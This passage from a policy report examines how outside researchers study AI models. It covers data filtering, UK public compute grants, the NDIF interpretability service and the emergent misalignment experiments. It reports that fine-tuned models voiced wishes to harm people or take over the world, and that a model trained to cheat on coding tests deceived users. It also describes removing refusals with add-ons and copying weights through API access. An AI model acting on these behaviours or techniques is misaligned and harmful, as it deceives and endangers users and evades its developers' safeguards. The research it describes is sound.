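The *Deep Ignorance* models are weak by commercial standards. They handle only text, they have had no training as assistants, and O'Brien and colleagues stopped pre-training once the baseline passed 50% on the full set of biology questions. The study covers one kind of knowledge, measured with multiple-choice questions. A stronger attack than those the researchers tried might also have drawn more of that knowledge out of the models.

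If the largest Pythia model had been limited to one billion weights, Biderman and colleagues would have found little connection between term frequency and accuracy, and might have concluded that there was none. Other effects may appear only in models larger than any public group has trained. For instance, a much more capable model might infer some of the biology removed from its training data from the chemistry and medicine that remained. O'Brien and colleagues call for larger filtered models to find out how the method scales.

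The evidence is mixed even among small models. O'Brien and colleagues cite an earlier study that reached similar conclusions about filtering with models of up to 500 million weights, so the result has held in models about 14 times larger. But two other groups that filtered out toxic text found that their models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues plausibly speculate that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small number of documents, but fails for general tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can show without knowing any particular facts.

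Larger open models help with part of the problem. CNA's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* reported that the research institute IFM released the K2 Horizon family in September 2026, with weights, training data, code and checkpoints for models of up to 375 billion parameters. Researchers can use these materials to study how a large model developed. Hardly any of them could afford to repeat the training with one thing changed, so they still mostly have to use small models to study causal questions.

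Results from small models are therefore most useful as a reason to ask a company to run a specific test. A developer of closed models could repeat the filtering experiment at its own scale, and an auditor with outside-the-box access could ask whether the developer had done so and what it found.

### Isambard-AI and its users

Researchers without a sponsor need a public cluster. Pythia and the *Deep Ignorance* models both depended on private suppliers of computing. Stability AI provided the processors for Pythia, and O'Brien and colleagues bought computing time for their pre-training, though they thank the operators of the Isambard cluster for making the attacks possible.

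The largest public cluster in Britain, Isambard-AI, is at the University of Bristol. It was designed with 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, each of which joins an H100 to a conventional processor. In *Isambard-AI*, McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods (2024) put its cost at more than £300 million over five or six years, including electricity and staff, and estimated that it would give Britain about 30 times the AI computing power it had before. The government announced the cluster shortly before the international AI Safety Summit of November 2023, and research on AI safety and trustworthiness was one of its priorities.

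The UK's AI Research Resource consists of Isambard-AI and Dawn, a smaller machine in Cambridge with 1,024 Intel processors. *AI Research Resource (AIRR)* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies, describes three ways to get access.

| Route | Who it is for | Most it offers | *Deep Ignorance* runs this would cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | First-time users from universities or industry | 10,000 GPU-hours in three months | None |
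| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized UK organisations developing products | 20,000 GPU-hours in three months | 1 |
| Innovator | Larger research partnerships | 150,000 GPU-hours in six months | 9 |

The Innovator route provides enough GPU time for serious experiments on small models, but somewhat less than a team would need to train Olmo 3's seven-billion-weight model from scratch. By the rule of thumb, that training would take roughly 175,000 GPU-hours if the chips ran at 40% of their top speed.

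Every project must take place in the UK and aim to benefit the country. The OECD entry lists healthcare and clean energy among the uses so far, and describes the resource as part of the government's plan for economic growth. It does not mention safety research. Researchers who want to retrain a model to find out why it misbehaves can apply, but they compete with many people who want to build things.

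Much of the new demand comes from companies. In April 2026 the government launched Sovereign AI, a £500 million unit that invests in British AI start-ups. Its press release, *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*, promised each start-up up to a million GPU-hours on the national machines, nearly seven times the most that the Innovator route offers. Six companies received the first allocations. In June Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reported more than 200 applications in three months, for over 67 million GPU-hours in all. Isambard-AI cannot supply that much in a year, even if it never stops:

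5,448 chips × 8,760 hours = 47.7 million GPU-hours

The requests would fill the whole machine for about 17 months. Applicants tend to ask for more than they need, and Dawn adds some capacity, so the real shortage is smaller than this suggests. The government has also promised £1 billion to expand the resource at least twentyfold by 2030. But it responded to the applications by doubling the start-ups' share, and until new machines arrive, the extra hours probably have to come from other users.

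Sovereign AI also has the right of first refusal on future investment in several of the companies. The state may therefore profit from what recipients do with the computing time it hands out, which gives it little reason to favour projects that look for faults.

Charities can set different priorities. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, has offered AI safety researchers free time on its own cluster. The cluster is far smaller than Isambard-AI, and its users depend on a single organisation and its donors.

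### What someone could build with the machine

A rough calculation shows how large a model someone could train on Isambard-AI. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. The whole of Isambard-AI would then deliver

5,448 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 2.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second

A chip's speed depends on how precisely it stores each number. O'Brien and colleagues give Nvidia's peak figure as 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for the 16-bit numbers they trained with. They measured 5.58 × 10¹⁴ in their own runs, or 56% of the peak. So the assumed speed is right, and 40% of the peak is a cautious figure for a run on 128 chips. Much larger runs usually lose more time to communication and breakdowns.

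| Training run | Compute | Whole machine at 40% of peak | Whole machine at the measured speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One *Deep Ignorance* model | 3.14 × 10²² FLOP | 4 hours | 3 hours |
| GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model (outside estimate) | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 106 days | 76 days |
| Grok 4, xAI's 2025 model (outside estimate) | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 7.3 years | 5.2 years |

McIntosh-Smith and colleagues advertise a much higher speed, 21 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, because they count operations on 8-bit numbers, which an H100 performs about four times as fast. A team that managed to train entirely in 8 bits at 40% efficiency could finish a run the size of GPT-4's in about 27 days, and one the size of Grok 4's in under two years.

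No user will get the whole machine for that long. A start-up with the full million GPU-hours could do about 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the 40% rate, which is 7% of the estimate for GPT-4 and 0.3% of the estimate for Grok 4. Training methods have improved since 2023, so the same compute now produces a better model. Even so, nobody is likely to use a grant of this kind to build a general-purpose model that rivals the leading companies' products.

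### Where total compute misleads

The reassurance applies only to general-purpose models, because specialised ones need much less compute. President Biden's executive order of 2023, since revoked, required companies to report general models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but set the threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences at 10²³. A grant of a million GPU-hours is small compared with the compute used to train GPT-4 and well below the first threshold, but it is about 14 times the second. Two of the first six start-ups, Prima Mente and Twig Bio, are building biological models, one to study brain disease and the other to engineer microbes for manufacturing. There is no sign that either is doing anything dangerous.

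*Future of Compute Review* (Heim and Anderljung, 2022) describes an AI system that could be dangerous despite its small size. Scientists used it to discover drugs, and it normally avoided toxic molecules. When they set it to look for toxic ones instead, it proposed several new molecules that it predicted would be more poisonous than known chemical weapons. Systems of this sort take a tiny fraction of the compute that goes into a leading language model.

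Fine-tuning an open-weight model takes even less compute, because its developer has already trained it. The attacks in *Deep Ignorance* used about 34 GPU-hours each, or 0.2% of the compute used to train the model. The smallest of the UK's standard allocations would cover nearly 300 of them. Larger models take more compute to fine-tune, but still little compared with training them. O'Brien and colleagues think that good data may be a bigger obstacle than processor time. They say the biology questions and texts used in their tests cost over $200,000 to make, and they expect a truly dangerous collection to be harder to put together.

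### More review for larger grants

Heim and Anderljung submitted their paper to a British government review of computing in August 2022, shortly after making a similar proposal to the designers of the US resource. They suggested that a public compute fund should have stricter requirements for larger grants. Small projects would face few requirements, while researchers on large ones would have to show that they had looked for ways the model could do harm and had taken steps to prevent it.

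They argue that models trained with more compute tend to perform better, and that better models can do more good and more harm. Compute is also easy to measure before a project starts, whereas there is no agreed measure of data quality. And because public computing time is scarce, officials have to choose between projects anyway and can consider how carefully each one handles risk. As in their American proposals, they also wanted the fund to host the resulting models behind an API.

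The most serious objection comes from their own example of the drug-discovery system. A rule based on the size of the grant would let such a project through with little review, along with almost any attempt to fine-tune an open-weight model. It would also delay a university group that wanted to retrain a large but harmless language model to study bias. Asking every applicant what data they will use and whether they will publish the weights would catch more of the risky projects, but the reviewers would need to know enough biology or computer security to judge the answers.

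Review also takes time, which burdens small teams more than large ones. *The Machine Learning Community Must Treat Compute Inequality as a First-Class Research Problem*, a 2026 position paper, argues that the concentration of computing power in a few well-resourced laboratories already shapes which questions researchers ask and whose results others can reproduce. A slow approval process would add to this inequality if it drove away the academics the fund is meant to serve, while companies kept training far larger models on their own machines without similar review.

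Applicants who fail a review can also rent what O'Brien and colleagues rented if they have a few hundred thousand dollars. That weakens the case for strict review of small grants, since a refusal would not stop a well-funded applicant. It weakens the case less for grants of a million GPU-hours. At the price O'Brien and colleagues paid, that much computing would cost tens of millions of dollars on the open market if their $476,000 covered only one or two runs, and several million if it covered ten.

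*Computing Commons*, a study by Davies and Vipra (2025) for the Ada Lovelace Institute, recommends that governments explore conditions on who uses public computing power, mainly to stop private companies from capturing its benefits. Sovereign AI's published criteria for its first six grants were strategic relevance, technical quality, potential to grow and need for computing power. They did not include misuse, although the unit may check for it at another stage. A sensible first condition would require teams that train biological or general language models on public machines, and plan to publish the weights, to say what they filtered out of the data. The *Deep Ignorance* filter used under 1% of the compute, so filtering would add little computation, at least for language models.

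## The National Deep Inference Fabric: shared access to the insides of open models

Once a developer has published a model's weights, outsiders can examine the model without asking permission and without training anything. Public weights are therefore a third option beside compute grants and company access. The difficulty is running the model. Llama 3.1 405B, which the American company Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up

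405 × 10⁹ × 2 bytes = 810 gigabytes

One of Nvidia's H200 processors holds 141 gigabytes, so a researcher needs at least six of them just to load the model.

A team at Northeastern University in Boston develops the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service that keeps large open-weight models loaded on shared processors. Researchers use the internet to send it experiments that can read and change the numbers inside a model while it runs. This gives them white-box access, but only to models whose weights are already public. In *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight*, NDIF's director, Bau (2024), says that most academics can no longer manage by themselves once models reach about 100 billion weights.

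### One experiment, step by step

A researcher starts by installing NNsight, a free extension to PyTorch, the programming library that many AI researchers use. NNsight downloads a skeleton of the model, which lists the layers and their sizes but contains no weights. She can then refer to any layer by name and specify what to do with the numbers that pass through it.

Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, give a small example that uses Llama 3.1 8B, a model with eight billion weights. They take two unfinished sentences, "The Colosseum is located in the city of" and "The Louvre is located in the city of". The model would normally finish the second with "Paris". A language model works through its layers in order, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called a vector, for every token. The experiment takes the vector that the sixth layer produces at the end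 of "Colosseum" and puts it in place of the one at the end of "Louvre". Researchers call this activation patching. In NNsight it takes about four lines:

```
with model.trace([colosseum, louvre], remote=True):
    states = model.model.layers[5].output[0]
    states[1, 6] = states[0, 5]
    scores = model.lm_head.output.save()
```

The first line supplies the two sentences and sets the experiment to run on NDIF. The second reads the sixth layer's vectors (numbering starts at zero). The third overwrites the Louvre vector, at position 6 of the second sentence, with the Colosseum vector from position 5 of the first. The last line saves the model's scores for every possible next word.

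After the change, the model finishes the Louvre sentence with "Rome". Nothing else differed between the two runs, so that one vector must carry enough information about the building for the later layers to name its city. The same information may also be elsewhere in the model. To find out, the researcher would repeat the patch at every layer and position and see which ones change the answer.

When Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues used the same method to raise three numbers in one of the model's later layers, the model completed "The truth is the" with "lie".

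### The intervention graph

NNsight doesn't run the four lines as the researcher writes them. It records them as an intervention graph, a description of the experiment that a computer can store, send and run later. The formal definition starts from the model's own calculation, which Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues treat as a graph *C* = (*V*, *A*, *E*). Here *V* is the set of values, *A* is the set of operations, and *E* is the set of arrows showing which values go into and come out of which operations. The experiment is a second, much smaller graph *C*′ = (*V*′, *A*′, *E*′). Two sets of arrows join it to the first:

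getters *G* ⊆ *V* × *A*′

setters *S* ⊆ *V*′ × *A*

A getter takes a value from the model into the experiment, and a setter puts a value from the experiment back into the model. In the Louvre experiment, one getter reads the Colosseum vector, a setter writes it over the Louvre vector before the seventh layer starts, and another getter reads the final scores.

The combined graph must not contain a loop. An experiment can't read a value from the twentieth layer and write it into the sixth in the same run, because the twentieth layer's value depends on the sixth's. Taken literally, the paper's condition is stricter and forbids an experiment from reading any value that its own change has affected, even though the Louvre experiment reads such a value.

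NNsight converts the finished graph into JSON, a plain text format, and sends it to NDIF, where it joins a queue. NDIF spreads a very large model over several groups of processors, each holding a slice of the weights. The first group receives the graph and passes a copy to the others. The model runs normally until it reaches a layer the experiment mentions. The server then gathers the layer's values from all the slices, applies the experiment's change, divides the values up again and continues. The researcher's computer downloads only the values she marked for saving.

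### Why many people can use one copy

On an ordinary supercomputer, each researcher reserves whole machines and loads a separate copy of the model. Ten people studying Llama 3.1 405B at the same time would fill 8.1 terabytes of processor memory with identical copies. NDIF needs only one copy, because the experiments differ only in their graphs, which are tiny. The server attaches a graph to the model for a single run and then removes it, so one person's changes don't affect the next person's results. Users who want to edit the weights work on a copy.

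Anthropic has a similar internal tool, Garçon, which lets staff run any code inside the model's calculation. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues explain that this makes it unsafe for users to share one copy of the model, so each user needs a separate copy. An intervention graph contains only recorded operations of known kinds, so NDIF can accept graphs from strangers.

Users of a shared system have to wait for one another. The version that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues tested ran requests one at a time. When they simulated up to 100 simultaneous users of Llama 3.1 8B, the median response time rose roughly in line with the number of users. They planned to let several experiments share a single run.

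### Speed and cost against a machine of one's own

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also compared NDIF with a reserved machine containing four Nvidia H100 processors, using activation patching on a batch of 32 sentences. OPT, in the middle row, is an older family of open-weight models from Meta. The last column is the loading time NDIF saves divided by the extra time it takes per batch.

| Model | Loading: own machine | Loading: NDIF | One batch: own machine | One batch: NDIF | Batches until the own machine catches up |
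|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0 s | 0.5 s | 0.33 s | 1.00 s | about 8 |
| OPT 66B | 23.7 s | 0.4 s | 1.89 s | 2.74 s | about 27 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43.6 s | 0.7 s | 1.99 s | 2.37 s | about 114 |

The paper claims that remote execution improves running time for models with three billion weights or more. But in its own figures, the run itself took longer through NDIF at every size, and the whole saving comes from not having to load the model. Mapping every layer and position in the Louvre experiment would take about ten batches, so a researcher who already owned a suitable machine might as well use it. NNsight can reduce the delay by bundling many runs into one request, so the last column probably understates how long NDIF remains faster.

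Most academics don't have four H100s, so whether they can run the experiment at all matters more to them than these comparisons. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues measured time, not money, but a rough calculation suggests that someone who reserves processors could pay mostly for idle time. A researcher who reserves six processors for an eight-hour day pays for 48 GPU-hours. If her experiments run on all six for ten minutes in total, she uses one GPU-hour, and the processors sit idle for the other 47 while she thinks about her results.

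Petals, an earlier service, shares the work of running a large model among volunteers who each host a few layers. It matched NDIF's speed when researchers only wanted the model's output, but was much slower when they changed values inside the model. For every change, Petals has to send a layer's values to the researcher's computer and back, while NDIF makes the change on the server.

### The models that researchers study

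Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues wanted to know whether research on models' insides had kept up with the models. They started with the 411 works cited in a 2024 review of the field and dropped surveys, tutorials and papers that studied only closed, custom-built or unusual models, which left 184 papers. For each, they recorded the largest model studied and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25%.

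Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40%, although far better open-weight models were available for much of that time. The median publicly released model was 2.7 times as large as the median studied model in 2019–2020, and 10.3 times as large in 2024.

These figures are rough, because all the papers came from one bibliography and some older models had no recorded score, so the researchers estimated one from the model's size. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that engineering obstacles explain part of the gap. A free service removes those obstacles, but researchers would still have good reasons to study small models. They are easier to understand completely, and the Pythia models come with checkpoints and training text that most larger models lack. Repeating the survey on papers from 2025 and 2026 would show whether NDIF has made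 a difference.

### Money, machines and models

NSF paid for NDIF, a partial answer to the 2022 call for a public hosting platform, with a $9 million grant to Northeastern.

The processors are at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) at the University of Illinois. NCSA's *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI* described the original plan to use the centre's new DeltaAI cluster. By April 2026, NDIF's *The Fabric* named Delta, another cluster at the same centre, with H200 and older A40 processors. NSF also lists NAIRR among the sources of computing, so part of the national programme's effort goes into examining models.

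In April 2026, NDIF's home page featured four models: Llama 3.1 405B, the image generator FLUX.1-Schnell, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, and GPT-J, an early open model from EleutherAI. NDIF's instructions for new users, *Get Started*, also mention smaller versions of Llama 3.1 and the DeepSeek-R1 models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Researchers can have other open models loaded on demand, including checkpoints saved during training. In principle, someone could repeat an experiment like the Louvre patch on each public checkpoint of a model such as Olmo to find when in training the model began to store information in that way.

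The service is free to researchers and teachers with an American affiliation or collaborator. Everyone else can run NNsight on their own hardware. NDIF's server code is also public, so the operators of a machine such as Isambard-AI could set up a version for British researchers.

### What outsiders have learned from it

NDIF reports 32 research papers, more than 1,000 citations, and use at over 100 universities and laboratories. It's hard to tell how many of the papers depended on the service. NDIF asks people to report any work that used NNsight or NDIF's servers, and NNsight also runs without the servers, so some of the listed studies may have used only the software. Work on Llama 3.1 405B, which NDIF opened to early testers in 2024, is the most likely to have needed the service, because few universities could have run the model themselves. The citations show that the tool is well known,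 but none of these counts measures how many faults anyone has found that developers missed.

This arrangement allows deep scrutiny, but only of some systems. Researchers don't get the training data unless the developer published it, and they can't see the filters and instructions a company adds when it turns a model into a product. The companies may have moved on to newer models by the time the researchers publish.

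Public weights are better than any company API for checking someone else's work, because no company can replace or retire them. Another group can rerun a saved intervention graph on the same Llama 3.1 405B weights years later. If NDIF lost its grant, a well-equipped laboratory could still repeat the experiment.

Several organizations share control over access. The Northeastern team runs the service, and NSF pays for it. Model developers also have some say, because NNsight fetches the skeleton from Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models, and some developers require users to apply first. Meta could in theory refuse a researcher whom NDIF had accepted. But a developer that has released its weights can't stop other people from examining them, and unlike companies in the NAIRR Pilot, it has no seat on a committee that reviews the research plan.

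### What could escape

NDIF cannot leak a model that is already public, so it contributes only slightly to proliferation, by supplying computing power. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues include sample code that trains an add-on for Llama 3.1 70B on NDIF's processors. The add-on is a small set of extra weights that changes the model's behaviour while the original weights stay fixed. After training, the server sends it to the user's computer. Someone could use the same method to train an add-on that removes the model's refusals, then combine it with a downloaded copy of the model.

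That person would gain little beyond free processor time. The attacks in *Deep Ignorance* took about 34 GPU-hours each on a model a tenth of the size, so even on a larger model they would save only a modest amount of computing. NDIF also requires users to log in through an academic identity service, and its operators could check incoming graphs for long training runs. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that tools for examining models may help people exploit their weaknesses, and they urge monitoring.

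### How far open models trail closed ones

Studies of open models are more informative about commercial products when the models are similarly capable. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found in 2024 that the best closed models scored higher on MMLU than the best open ones, and that the models researchers studied were much further behind. MMLU also understates the differences between strong models because they all answer most of its questions correctly.

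A hosting service can add a delay of its own. In April 2026, Llama 3.1 405B was 21 months old, and DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, was 15 months old. If closed models had reached the same level *x* months before the open one appeared, people studying the open model were examining abilities that the leading companies had reached 21 + *x* or 15 + *x* months earlier. On-demand loading can shorten the 21- or 15-month part of the delay if a newer model fits on the machines, but it doesn't reduce *x*.

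Even with *x* close to zero, an open model would be an imperfect substitute for a closed one. Two models can get the same score on a test after training on different text with different methods. Researchers who find that Llama stores a building's location in its sixth layer learn little about where a model from Anthropic would store it, and a bad habit caused by one company's data may not exist in another company's model. Methods transfer better than findings do. If a technique for detecting lies fails on an open model, where researchers can check it thoroughly, an auditor shouldn't rely on it when examining a closed one.

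A small lag also means that dangerous abilities reach the public sooner. Bau's example is Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose developer, Stability AI, published the weights. People used it to make sexual deepfakes and child abuse images, and the company had no practical way to stop them because so many people had copied the model.

The lag therefore gives defenders warning. If evaluators find that a closed model helps with some type of cyberattack, defenders have roughly *x* months to prepare before anyone can download a model that does the same. They get that warning only if somebody examined the closed model thoroughly when it was new. So as open models catch up, they become more useful for research, and early access to closed models becomes more urgent. Open models may not catch up at the same rate in every subject, though. The filtering experiments of O'Brien and colleagues suggest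 that an open model could match closed ones on general knowledge but lag far behind them on knowledge of biological weapons.

Governments can examine open models without anyone's consent. In March 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology was looking for companies to host open-weight models for its evaluations of national security risks, according to CDO Magazine's *NIST Seeks Industry Partners to Host Open-Weight AI Models* (2026). At that stage it was only asking what suppliers could offer, but the notice suggests that even a federal agency that tests AI may prefer to have someone else run the models.

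### What a closed model would need

Bau wrote in 2024 that the same design could one day serve closed models through a network of hosts, some with technical protection against theft and some run by neutral third parties. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues call this technically feasible and encourage companies to adopt it. There is no sign that any company has. In April 2026 NDIF still described its service as one for open models. OpenAI was on the list, but NDIF needed no agreement with the company because it had already published gpt-oss-20B for anyone to use.

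The first problem would be protecting the weights. NNsight allows users to read them, which is harmless when they are public. Switching that feature off would not be enough. Many of the steps inside a model multiply an input vector *x* by a table of weights *W*:

*y* = *W* *x*

A user who can set *x* and read *y* can set the first entry of *x* to 1 and the rest to 0, which makes *y* the first column of *W*. She can copy the whole model by repeating this for every column of every table. The ability to change a layer's input and read its output makes NDIF useful for research, but it also lets a user slowly copy a model.

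Bau's solution is to limit how much data can leave the server, so that stealing a model would take everyone's combined bandwidth for many months or years. For a model with a trillion weights, or 2 terabytes, a limit that made copying last a year would allow about 5.5 gigabytes a day across all users, or some 330,000 vectors of the size that Llama 3.1 70B uses. The Louvre experiment would use very little of this, since it only needs the final scores. A project that needed millions of vectors to train a classifier would run into the limit, but it could train the classifier on the server and download only the result. The limit gives less protection against a rougher copy, which at four bits per weight instead of 16 would take only three months.

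NNsight's skeleton would also be awkward, because it reveals how many layers a model has and how wide they are, which companies often keep secret. A company could instead offer a few numbered access points. Researchers could then read and change some internal values without knowing exactly where in the model those values were, which would make the access grey-box.

There would also be a risk of misuse that barely arises with open models. Someone who can alter a model's internal values may be able to stop it from refusing requests, so the host would have to treat the service like access to a helpful-only model, approving users individually, logging their experiments and reading some of the outputs. A company would be able to see from those logs what its critics were looking for. Bau proposes neutral hosts partly because businesses don't like to give their fine-tuning data to an AI developer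 that might compete with them, and an auditor has at least as much reason to keep her work from the company she is auditing.

A neutral host would need a copy of the weights, though, and each extra copy increases the risk of theft. A company that ran the service on its own computers would avoid that risk but could still watch researchers, swap the model or end the project. The best compromise is probably for the company to keep the weights while an outside body approves the researchers and holds the logs, under a contract that fixes the model version and protects the researchers' right to publish. Garçon suggests that at least one company could build the technical part.

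Bau argues to AI companies that software firms would invest more in products built on a model they could inspect and control. This may be true of some firms, but AI companies already sell access to their models without letting anyone look inside, so the promise of extra business seems unlikely to persuade them by itself.

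## Research access through company APIs: the emergent misalignment experiments

Outsiders cannot load OpenAI's or Anthropic's closed models onto a shared service like NDIF, so they have to examine these models through what the companies offer, mostly an API. OpenAI's API has also included fine-tuning. A customer uploads example conversations, OpenAI trains a private copy of a model on them, and the customer can send requests to that copy but never receives its weights.

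In early 2025, outside researchers used this service to find that training a model to do one bad thing can make it behave maliciously in general. Others reproduced the effect in open-weight models, and OpenAI then looked for the cause inside its own model. Because these groups studied the same behaviour with different access, it is fairly easy to tell what each kind of access added.

### Training GPT-4o to write insecure code

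Jan Betley and colleagues reported the discovery in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code, as intended. But when the researchers asked it about subjects unrelated to programming, it sometimes replied that it would harm or kill people, or that it wanted to take over the world. The training examples contained nothing like this. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment. A misaligned model behaves against the wishes of its developers and users.

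Two controls narrowed down the cause. GPT-4o did not become malicious after fine-tuning on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for a computer security class. The security flaws alone therefore can't explain the effect, which seems to depend on answers that look like the work of someone willing to harm an unsuspecting user.

The model gave misaligned answers 6% of the time on the 48 questions that Betley and colleagues chose in advance. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the best-known figure, 20%, comes from eight questions they picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. The 6% figure is the better guide to how often the model misbehaves.

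This discovery needed grey-box access, which any paying customer could get at the time. Black-box access would not have been enough, since GPT-4o does not behave this way until someone retrains it. Betley and colleagues could see that GPT-4o had changed, but they could not read its activations to find out how. Schreiber and Goldstein add that OpenAI's service provides no checkpoints, so outsiders also could not see when in training the change appeared.

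### Repeating the experiment on open models

Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned open-weight models on their own machines. They found the effect in several, most strongly in Alibaba's programming model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. This ruled out something peculiar to OpenAI's data or training service as the cause.

Turner and colleagues (2025) then looked for the simplest set-up that still produced the effect. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's own study of the effect, reports that Turner's team tried models with as few as 0.5 billion weights. One model with 14 billion weights gave misaligned answers 40% of the time, and 99% of its answers were coherent.

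Turner and colleagues also made the training itself smaller. Most of these experiments use LoRA, a method that trains a small correction to the weights, like the add-on in NDIF's sample code. For a table of weights *W*, the new table is

*W*′ = *W* + *s* × *B* × *A*

*B* is tall and narrow, *A* is short and wide, and the length of their shared side is the rank, *r*. The fixed number *s* scales the correction. If *W* has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, it holds 25 million numbers, while a rank-1 correction holds only 10,000. Turner and colleagues reduced the correction to rank 1 and added it to a single table.

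Searching for a cause is much easier in a few thousand numbers than in billions. Using a similar model, Soligo and colleagues (2025) found a direction in the activations that controlled emergent misalignment. Adding it made a normal model misaligned, and removing it made many different misaligned models behave better. Outsiders could do this work only because they had the models' weights.

Schreiber and Goldstein asked how general the effect is. They tested GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models with between 4 billion and 671 billion weights. They trained each open model on 5,400 examples of insecure code and, separately, on secure code, and then repeated both runs with a second random seed. Each resulting model completed 240 unfinished sentences three times. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the completions from 0 to 10, where 10 means fully aligned. The measure of emergent misalignment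 was the gap

Δ = average score after secure code − average score after insecure code

Comparing a model trained on bad answers with one trained on good answers separates the effect of the bad answers from the slight loss of alignment that any fine-tuning can cause. When given the sentence "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would" to complete, DeepSeek-V3.1, a large Chinese model, wrote "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but described tracking the person down with a gun after training on insecure code.

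GPT-4o had a gap of 2.38 points. Of the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B had a statistically significant gap with both seeds, and three others did with only one. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that the effect grows with model size and is reliable only above about 200 billion weights.

That threshold is uncertain. Llama 3.1 70B had an average gap of about 1.5, larger than Qwen3-235B's 1.1, but one of Llama's two results was not statistically significant. The assumed figure of 200 billion weights for GPT-4o is also an outside estimate, since OpenAI has not published the number.

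The choice of training data also affects the results. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead of code, all 12 models became significantly more misaligned. Turner and colleagues had also used harmful advice, which probably explains why they saw strong effects in small models. But part of the medical result is unsurprising, because advice that endangers patients is close in subject to test sentences about harm.

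With the open models, Schreiber and Goldstein could also save checkpoints every five steps. Most models learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned more generally, so stopping early avoided the misalignment and kept 93% of the coding skill on average. This worked much worse for medical advice, where the skill and the misalignment developed together. With GPT-4o they had no checkpoints, so they couldn't watch how a setting affected the model during training. As outsiders working on a closed model, they still found a useful fix. Training at 3% of the default learning rate cut the gap from 2.38 to 0.56 while the model kept 97.7% of its performance on the task.

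The latest work on open models has better controls. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* uses eight models and 13 harmful training sets, 12 of which have a matching set with the same prompts and good answers. If the researchers trained every model on every set, that makes

8 × (13 + 12) = 200 training runs

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) uses only one random seed for each run, which is a weakness because Schreiber and Goldstein's two seeds often disagreed. It also uses an uncommon rule for *s*, the strength of the LoRA correction. The usual rule divides a chosen number α by the rank *r*, while the paper's rule divides α by the square root of the rank. With α = 64 and *r* = 32, the usual rule gives 2 and the paper's gives about 11. Two groups could therefore both report "rank 32, alpha 64" and train their models quite differently. Researchers who run the training themselves can check which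 rule is used, but customers of a company's service know only what the company tells them.

Raw compute also lets researchers change the pre-training. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), Tice and colleagues (2026) compared models pre-trained on four mixtures of data. All four became misaligned after narrow fine-tuning, including the one that was best behaved beforehand. Better pre-training data may therefore protect less against emergent misalignment than it did against knowledge of biological weapons in *Deep Ignorance*.

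### Looking inside GPT-4o

OpenAI published its study in June 2025, about four months after the discovery. Wang and colleagues first widened the original experiment by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of bad advice in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Bad advice in every subject produced misalignment, while matching sets of good advice did not.

They then looked for the cause with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few simpler parts. If *x* is the vector of activations for one token, the autoencoder approximates it as

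*x* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ + *b*

Each *d*ᵢ is a fixed direction, called a latent, *f*ᵢ measures how active that latent is, and *b* is a constant vector. Nearly all the *f*ᵢ are zero for any one token, so a researcher can look at the few active latents and see which texts activate them most. OpenAI trained its autoencoder, which had 2.1 million latents, on part of GPT-4o's pre-training text.

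Wang and colleagues measured how active each latent was on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning, and kept the 1,000 that had risen most. To find out which of these actually caused misalignment, they added a multiple *c* of each direction to the activations of the original GPT-4o:

*x*′ = *x* + *c* *d*ᵢ

They also subtracted the directions from the misaligned models. Ten latents had the strongest effects both when added and when subtracted. The most powerful was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the team called it the "toxic persona". The team thinks GPT-4o learned from its pre-training text to imitate many kinds of character. Fine-tuning on bad answers would then strengthen its imitation of villains, because villains give bad answers, and the model would pick up their other habits too. The experiments fit this explanation well, although the team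 says it understands only part of how the latents produce particular behaviours.

This one latent's activity separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in the comparison. It also gave earlier warning than questioning the model. When only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, the latent was already more active, but the model still gave no misaligned answers to the test questions. Wang and colleagues also trained GPT-4o to cheat on programming tasks. The resulting model scored 0% on the main test for misalignment, so an outsider with only those test questions would have found nothing wrong. But the latent was more active than in a model trained without cheating, and further tests found that the cheating model deceived users more.

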